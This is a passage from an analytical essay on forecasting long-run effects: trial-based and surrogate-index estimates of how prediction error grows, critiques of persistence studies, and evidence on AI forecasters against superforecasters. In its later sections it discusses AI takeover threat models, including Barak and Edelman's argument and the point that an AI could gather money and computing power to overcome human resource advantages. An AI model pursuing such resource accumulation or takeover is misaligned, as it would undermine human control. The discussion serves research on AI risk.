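Part of the remaining error comes from the trials, because a trial with a limited number of participants measures its effect imperfectly. For the 538 effects where Vivalt could estimate this sampling error, removing it raised the model's skill against zero from 0.50 to 0.62. The forecasts also needed little shrinkage, since the line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86. The models gave wider ranges for the effects they predicted worse, so a planner could tell which forecasts to trust less.

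The sample probably favours the models somewhat. It includes only trials with detailed plans and results that could be matched to them, and these may be the easiest to forecast. It also mixes outcomes measured at different times, so the overall scores can't be used to measure how fast predictability decays.

### Forecasts five to ten years ahead

To test longer horizons without waiting a decade, the economist David Rhys Bernard used trials that were already under way. His Manifund funding request, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, describes the design. The only public results came from an early survey, typically two years after the start of the trial. Forecasters predicted the effects five to ten years after the start, which Bernard would soon be able to check. A forecast for year ten was in practice an eight-year forecast, because nobody outside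 the trial could know what had happened since year two.

In seven trials, 511 people made 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects. Academics and experienced forecasters were both more accurate than lay people. Experienced forecasters scored better than academics when the scoring covered the whole range of outcomes a person considered likely, but Manifund reports no significant difference between the two groups in the error of their single central forecasts. All the groups were overconfident, the experienced forecasters least so. Bernard recruited fewer than the 30 experienced forecasters he wanted, so the evidence for their advantage comes from a small group.

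Neither experienced forecasters nor academics consistently beat simple benchmarks, so a donor should not expect much from an expert's unaided guess about year ten. This doesn't show that foresight fades quickly, because Bowen's behavioural scientists couldn't beat simple rules either, and many of the experiments they predicted were probably short.

The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants extra information about good forecasting practice, the programme or the local setting, and found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy. Vivalt found that AI forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer descriptions, but authors may write more about studies that are easier to predict. The randomised test is better evidence than this correlation, at least for human forecasters, and it suggests that extra detail helps little.

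### How fast the noise grows

Bernard's most direct estimate of decay comes from statistical forecasts instead of human ones. It uses the surrogate index, a method for predicting a long-run effect from early results:

1. Find a group of people, outside the trial, whose early and late outcomes are both known.
2. Fit a model that predicts their late outcomes from their early ones.
3. Apply the model to the early outcomes of everyone in the trial.
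4. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

Suppose a grant raised incomes by $100 after two years. If people in the outside group who were $100 ahead in year two were typically $40 ahead in year ten, the grant's predicted effect in year ten is $40.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the method on nine development trials whose long-run results were known. The predictions were too low on average. One possible reason is that the method counts only benefits that show up in the early measurements. If a grant lets a family keep its children in school, and nobody measured schooling, the prediction will leave out the effect on the children's later earnings.

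Bernard, working for Rethink Priorities, used eight trials to estimate how prediction error grows with the time horizon. The trials tested cash payments in Colombia, Mexico, Sri Lanka and Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan, an anti-poverty programme in India, and two programmes in Kenya, one of which treated children for parasitic worms. The deworming trial lasted 20 years and the others between 5 and 12. Bernard measured every effect in standard deviations of the untreated group's outcomes and added 0.047 to each prediction to remove the average bias. He used the remaining squared error as his measure of noise.

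He then compared predictions of the same result over different time horizons. For example, the effect of deworming on income in year ten can be predicted from data up to year two (an eight-year horizon) or year six (a four-year horizon). The question is equally hard in both cases, so this comparison avoids the problem that made long-range forecasts on public websites look deceptively good.

The squared error grew by 0.0009 a year, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.0013 to 0.0031) includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no growth. The growth looked roughly linear, although the data were too sparse to show much of a curve. Counting only this growth, the typical error would take about 45 years to reach 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists often call a small effect. Rethink Priorities' figure of 231 years is for the *squared* error to reach 0.2.

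Bernard converted noise into a weight using the shrinkage formula, with a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of 0.054, the variance of true effects across the trials. An estimate then keeps about 76% of its value at 20 years, 38% at 100 years, 10% at 561 years and 1% at 6,168 years. The post's introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years for the last two, but those figures don't follow from its inputs. The weight falls to 10% when the noise is nine times the prior variance. With noise growing by 0.0009 a year, that takes 9 × 0.054 ÷ 0.0009 = 540 years, which is close to 561 given rounding.

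The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| How the noise grows | Years until an estimate keeps 10% | Years until it keeps 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily, at the central estimate | 561 | 6,168 |
| Steadily, at the top of the confidence interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| Steadily, at the central estimate without comparing within questions | 187 | 2,047 |
| Faster and faster (in proportion to t^1.5) | 68 | 337 |
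| More and more slowly (in proportion to t^(2/3)) | 13,276 | 484,318 |

We cannot tell from twenty years of data which of the last two rows is closer to the truth, and their 10% points differ by a factor of almost 200. Even the range of steady rates is wide enough to reverse a decision. The earlier example compared a project expected to yield 100 a year for 50 years with one expected to yield 50 a year from year 200 to year 1,000. After shrinkage, the distant project is worth more at Bernard's central rate (about 4,360 against 3,670) but less at the top of the confidence interval (about 1,350 against 2,370).

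In these data, errors in predicting the programmes' effects grew slowly, if at all, over roughly a decade. Only the deworming trial provides evidence beyond 12 years, and 561 years is 28 times as long as that trial lasted. Over such a span, wars, migrations and new technologies would change how early outcomes relate to later ones. Nobody could build a surrogate index for year 561 either, because that would require records of people, or their descendants, over the same period.

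Even the first decade may look more predictable than it was. Rethink Priorities note that researchers may be more likely to return to trials with large early effects, and those trials could be easier to predict. The outside group might also give the model an unfair advantage. If its members lived through the same recession or harvest as the people in the trial, the model's data reflect events that a forecaster in year two couldn't have known about.

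### Whether effects last for centuries

Trials are too short to show whether effects last for generations, so economists have looked at historical data instead. Many studies of "persistence" report that differences between places today closely match differences between the same places in the distant past. If so, some causes have effects that last for centuries, contrary to Thorstad's suggestion that large lasting effects are rare.

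The economist Morgan Kelly argues that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in most respects. Two unrelated traits that both happen to vary from north to south, for example, will be correlated. Suppose a researcher compares 100 districts and finds a correlation of 0.3 between an old institution and modern income. If the districts were independent, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about once in 400 tries. But if the districts form ten regions, and those within a region are nearly identical, the researcher has only about ten independent observations, and chance would produce such a correlation about 40% of the time.

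In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied three basic checks for such geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Kelly's VoxEU article *The standard errors of persistence* explains that spatial noise can appear ordered. None of the 28 papers it examined reported the standard test for whether neighbouring errors are related.

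It is less clear how large the correction should be. Kelly's *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* found that different ways of adjusting for the problem give markedly different answers, and Conley and Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024) has since proposed a new kind of regression to deal with it. A result that loses its statistical significance may still be true, so Kelly's criticism removes much of the evidence that effects last for centuries without providing evidence that they fade.

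Even a sound persistence study doesn't show that anybody could have foreseen the lasting effects it finds. If rulers introduced 200 reforms in 1700, and ten still affect incomes today, six for the better and four for the worse, a historian with good data could find all ten. But an adviser in 1700 would have had to pick them out of the 200 and tell the good from the bad, using only what people knew at the time. If nobody could do that, the expected effect of each reform on today's incomes would have been the average over all 200, including the 190 that had no lasting effect.

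Good evidence that effects persist would still give a planner a reason to shrink estimates of distant effects less, but only if those estimates track the lasting differences between actions.

### Trials that would measure the decay

The most useful step would be to keep following people in trials that have already ended. Researchers should choose these trials at random or before looking at the early results, so that programmes that started well aren't overrepresented. When each trial starts, and again after every survey, they should also record forecasts of its effects at the same later dates. AI models could supply many of these forecasts cheaply, alongside people and a surrogate index. The benchmarks would include assuming no effect, the average effect of similar programmes, or a continuation of the last measured effect.

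Based on Bernard's data, researchers would need about 95 trials like the eight he used to have an 80% chance of telling a growth rate of 0.0009 from zero. The uncertainty in the estimate would have to be about 3.4 times smaller, which takes nearly 12 times as much data because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. If the trials covered horizons twice as long and were otherwise similar, about 24 would be enough. A few dozen trials with results after 20 to 40 years would therefore be much more informative than the present set, and would begin to show whether the growth in noise speeds up or slows down.

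Historical lotteries could extend the record to a century or more. Where officials distributed land or school places by lot, researchers could compare the descendants of winners and losers without relying on differences between regions. Letters and official reports from the time might also show what people expected the prizes to achieve, which would let researchers test whether the effects were foreseen as well as whether they lasted. There are unlikely to be many such cases.

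Neither kind of study can settle how well people foresee the effects that matter most to longtermists. Researchers can randomise grants between villages, but they have only one world in which to try to prevent extinction or lock-in. They could still use randomised trials to test some intermediate steps, such as whether a training course reduces laboratory accidents, but they would have to rely on judgement about whether fewer accidents meant a lower risk of extinction.

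## Whether greater intelligence sees further

The records of human forecasters do not show how far ahead a much more intelligent planner could see. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that such a planner might not see much further than we do. In their view, complicated systems become unpredictable beyond some finite distance, where even the best forecaster can do no better than a simple rule, such as predicting the average. Extra intelligence therefore helps most at middle distances, where forecasting is hard but still possible.

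For example, two forecasters study a chaotic system in which errors double at every step until they approach the baseline's error. One starts with an error about 1% of the baseline's, and the other starts with an error one-thousandth as large as the first's.

| Steps ahead | Ordinary forecaster's skill | Better forecaster's skill | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
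| 10 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A thousandfold improvement lets a forecaster see only ten steps further. A step might be an hour for clouds and a decade for something that changes slowly, so the argument does not establish a single time horizon beyond which intelligence stops helping.

Barak and Edelman apply this reasoning to jobs. Unlike an engineer's bridge design, which others can judge before it is built, a chief executive's strategy can't be judged with confidence until the company has followed it. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. They expect AI to outclass unaided human engineers, but think an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any. They conclude that an AI with long-term goals would struggle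 to take over the world, because it would face people equipped with powerful AI that has short-term goals.

Another argument is that long strategies are hard to learn by trial and error. If every action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps but only 0.004% get through 1,000, so a system rewarded only at the end would almost never learn what works.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the narrower prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the remaining error is irreducible, which leaves little room for improvement.

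### What the weather and Swedish executives show

Barak and Edelman first cite weather forecasting. Decades of better models have greatly improved forecasts a few days ahead, but accuracy still falls sharply at longer ranges. AI weather models beat the older ones on many measures but haven't extended the useful range much. Global warming is different, because a forecaster who understood carbon dioxide had a larger advantage over someone predicting "no change" at thirty years than at five.

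Their second piece of evidence is a set of scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average for all men the average man in each occupation scored.

| Occupation | Score above average |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
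| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman point out that leaders make longer-range decisions than doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

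The scores are weak evidence for this. They rise with firm size among chief executives, and larger firms presumably pose harder strategic problems. An average score also reflects who gets the job, not how much intelligence improves the work. If intelligence correlated with leadership ability at only 0.25, and every firm hired from the best 0.1% of leaders, those leaders would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the average for chief executives of large firms. That correlation would still mean that other qualities matter more, as Barak and Edelman believe. But differences between people may be a poor guide to a machine far outside the human range.

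A small advantage in foresight can also be worth a lot. The heads of the large Swedish firms earned three times as much as the doctors, presumably because their decisions affected so much money. A strategy that raises the value of a $100 billion company by 1% is worth $1 billion.

The division between short-range and long-range work is also blurry. One reader of the essay replied that scientists depend on long programmes too, such as the mathematician Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman later turned into a proof.

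### Pinball and the limits of chaos

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power would still be bound by physical laws. Its performance on some tasks would have a low ceiling, they argue, because no instrument can measure the present perfectly and chaos magnifies any error.

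In Heninger's (2023) example of a pinball machine, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks.

Heninger and Johnson accept that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, though in some systems even those change unpredictably. They also suspect, though they regard this as partly unresolved, that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people precisely.

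However, a critic in the forum discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that good players can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger had already explained that professionals do this by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up the same ramp again and again, avoiding the chaotic part of the table. They can therefore keep scoring despite the limit on predicting the ball's bounces.

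Another way to escape the limit is to intervene. If an error of one millimetre grows fivefold with every bounce, it exceeds 15 metres after six bounces, making the prediction worthless. A device that nudged the ball back to within a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce would keep it within five millimetres of that path. The same critic argues that fast control, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. Fusion reactors, for example, use fast but fairly simple controllers to hold a plasma that would otherwise disperse in milliseconds.

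A planner can also choose a plan that doesn't depend on an impossible forecast, as a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests. Nobody can predict where hurricanes will strike in 2050, but a government can reduce the damage they do by ending subsidies now for houses on exposed coasts.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also imply that people can't plan successfully, though they do. The argument would show a limit on AI in particular only if people had already found most of the world's predictable patterns. Nobody has shown this, and continued scientific progress is evidence against it.

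These replies show that chaos alone does not tightly limit what an intelligent planner can achieve. The limits could still be tight in politics or business, where a planner often lacks the means to push events back on course and its rivals are trying to push them elsewhere. Another participant in the pinball discussion points out that even a perfect player of the board game Go would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. By the same reasoning, people with enough resources could hold off a cleverer opponent. But an AI can collect money and computing power without predicting what it will need them for, so it might overcome that disadvantage through ordinary work that doesn't require long-range prediction.

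### Small advantages that compound

A forecaster who is only slightly more accurate than others may still gain a great deal by using that advantage often. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets and stakes 2% of their funds on each will typically grow those funds by about 0.02% per bet. The gain is about 0.2% after ten bets, but after 10,000 the funds have grown about sevenfold. This favours short-range forecasts, because a planner can make thousands of them in the time it takes to learn the result of one ten-year forecast.

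In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a startup founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. That is growth of about 5% a day. Alexander believes the founder, but people whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it, and such growth must stop once the bets become large compared with the market.

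Small advantages compound, which weakens the comparison between engineers and chief executives. A company's success depends on a few large strategic choices and on thousands of smaller ones about prices, hiring and contracts. A firm run by AI could overtake a rival run by a human by making each small choice slightly better, without any plan too subtle for people to follow. Barak and Edelman could reply that the human chief executive would have AI help with those choices too. The AI firm's advantage would then come from whatever the human slows down or gets wrong.

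*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of forecasts about business ventures, argues that strategic foresight requires combining many weak signals, and that people do this inconsistently, often giving different answers to the same question. An AI with less of this random error could make better strategic forecasts, even where most of the uncertainty is irreducible.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

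In 2024 the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language models. *ForecastBench* (2024) found that superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096, against 0.122 for the best language model, on questions 7 to 180 days ahead (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

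AI caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events.

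Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those people would have done on today's questions. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the participants worked under severe time pressure and not in teams. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute agrees that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and has planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

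Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of the best AI systems against a team of professional forecasters. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
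|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. The number of professionals, out of ten, who individually beat every AI system fell from nine in the spring to four in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition.

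So far, these results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has matched teams of trained forecasters without clearly passing them. But we would also see these results if AI were about to move ahead. If the scores stay near zero for several more seasons while models keep improving in other ways, that will be good evidence that both teams are close to the limit. A clear and lasting lead for AI on geopolitical questions would refute the prediction.

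### Whether the advantage shrinks with distance

All of these tournaments cover short horizons. The spring questions concerned events between January and May 2026, according to Metaculus. ForecastBench includes questions about data series with horizons of up to ten years (ForecastBench, 2025), but the project began in 2024, so its first three-year questions will have answers in 2027 and its first ten-year questions in 2034. The questions with answers so far are mostly the shortest-range ones, and the headline scores combine different horizons. Parity with superforecasters is therefore almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead.

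*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) does separate its results by time before the outcome. It tested models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, 76% of them in sport. Several leading models were more accurate than the market's prices well before the result, but less accurate in the final hours. The AI advantage was greater further from the result, but probably because traders react faster to breaking news. The models also had access to the market's prices, so they only had to improve on them.

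The comparison with the longest forecast horizon comes from economics. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), AI forecasts of economic growth two years ahead had a typical error of 0.60 percentage points, against 0.90 for human forecasters. At many shorter horizons, the two were about equally accurate. But many of the comparisons cover periods included in the model's training data, so some of the AI forecasts may have drawn on outcomes in that data.

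A simulated world removes that problem and provides answers at once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight. The researchers stopped 11 games at turn 60 and gave every model the same report on each game. The models then answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions about the state of the world 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities.

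Across 31 models, general ability correlated at 0.63 with accuracy at 30 turns. The correlation fell to 0.29 at 150 turns, which would fit intelligence mattering less with distance, but rose to 0.56 at 210. With so few models, the 95% range for the 150-turn correlation is about −0.07 to 0.59, and a few surprising wars could change the pattern because there were only 11 games. Nine leading models had an average Brier score of 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than always saying 50%. The abler models may have done better at that distance because they were less overconfident, rather than because they foresaw much more.

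The pattern was very different when the models had to give a range of values, such as how much gold a civilisation would have. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that the correlation between ability and accuracy fell from 0.67 at 30 turns to −0.42 at 210, meaning that abler models did worse at the longest horizon. They were better at spotting accelerating growth but extended it too far, so their highest estimates were much too high when a war or collapse ended the growth. A yes-or-no question hides this mistake, because a forecaster who expects 30 cities and one who expects 3,000 can give the same answer about whether there will be more than 25.

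Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. For 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, the correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy was 0.64 at two weeks and −0.42 at 16 weeks. More capable models were still more accurate on artificial series that grew linearly before a sudden drop, so the reversal seems to require accelerating growth followed by a break in the trend. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

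This is a failure of judgment and probably not a limit on what anyone could know, since the models could have allowed for growth stopping. For measles, one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease reduced the reversal at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08, but the same kind of hint did not help with hyperinflation. Newer models may make the mistake less often. Until they do, a planner should not assume that the most capable model gives the best long-range forecast of something growing fast.

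On present evidence, AI's advantage does not shrink steadily as forecasts look further ahead. It grew over a few days on the betting exchange, dipped and recovered on yes-or-no questions about the game, and became a disadvantage for accelerating quantities. None of these results shows the advantage peaking at middle distances, as Barak and Edelman predicted, but none covers a wide enough range of real horizons to rule that out.

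### Long tasks and distant outcomes

AI systems can now work on much longer tasks, but that doesn't mean they see further ahead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that, about half the time, public models complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A programmer can run the code every few minutes and fix whatever fails, so a 27-hour task may never require a forecast more than an hour ahead. By contrast, the forecasters in Tetlock's 25-year study spent about a minute on each country.

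Simulated businesses are closer to strategy, because early decisions affect later profits. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models order stock and set prices for a simulated vending machine over months of simulated time. The best model of the time turned $500 into an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried it reached about $840. But every model had some runs that failed, often because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. These are failures to keep track of the present, so the scores measured reliability at least as much as foresight. A model that never lost track of its orders could do very well by restocking whatever had sold last week.

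To test Barak and Edelman's claim, a simulation of a chief executive's job would need harder choices, such as whether to build a factory that takes three years to pay for itself while demand changes and rivals respond. The results would support the claim if the AI outperformed a person with the same AI advisers only on restocking and pricing, and would count against it if the AI also made better decisions about factories.

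### A test of the dispute

The central question is how much accuracy improves with ability at each horizon, when all the forecasters know the same things. Newer models are usually both more capable and better informed about recent events, so ordinary tournaments can't separate the two. A suitable test would work as follows:

1. Developers train several models of different sizes on the same text, which ends at a fixed date.
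2. Each model receives the same file of information and no access to the web. People receive it too, some working alone and some with one of the models.
3. All of them forecast the same quantities one week, one month, six months, one year, three years and five years ahead. They give ranges as well as yes-or-no probabilities.
4. The organisers set simple baselines in advance and compare how much skill rises with ability at each horizon.

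If Barak and Edelman are right, extra ability will help most at a middle horizon and hardly at all beyond some later one, and the best AI alone will have little advantage at long range over a person using it. If that later horizon moved outwards with each larger model, greater intelligence would make it possible to predict further ahead, and the size of each move would show how fast the returns diminish. The organisers should report fast-changing and slow-changing subjects separately, since the limit could be weeks for one and decades for another.

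Researchers could avoid a five-year wait by training the models only on text from before, say, 2015 and asking them about the years since. Keeping later information out is difficult. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on past questions in which later information leaked into 1.65% of search results.

Simulated worlds could answer part of the question sooner. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same game many times from the same position, which would show how likely each outcome was and remove most of the luck from the scores. They have also run games with and without a change, such as an extra 500 gold for one civilisation, so researchers can score causal forecasts as well. The models could then play the game. If more capable models won more often without becoming better at predicting the world 200 turns ahead, good strategy in that world would depend more on control than on predicting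 the far future.
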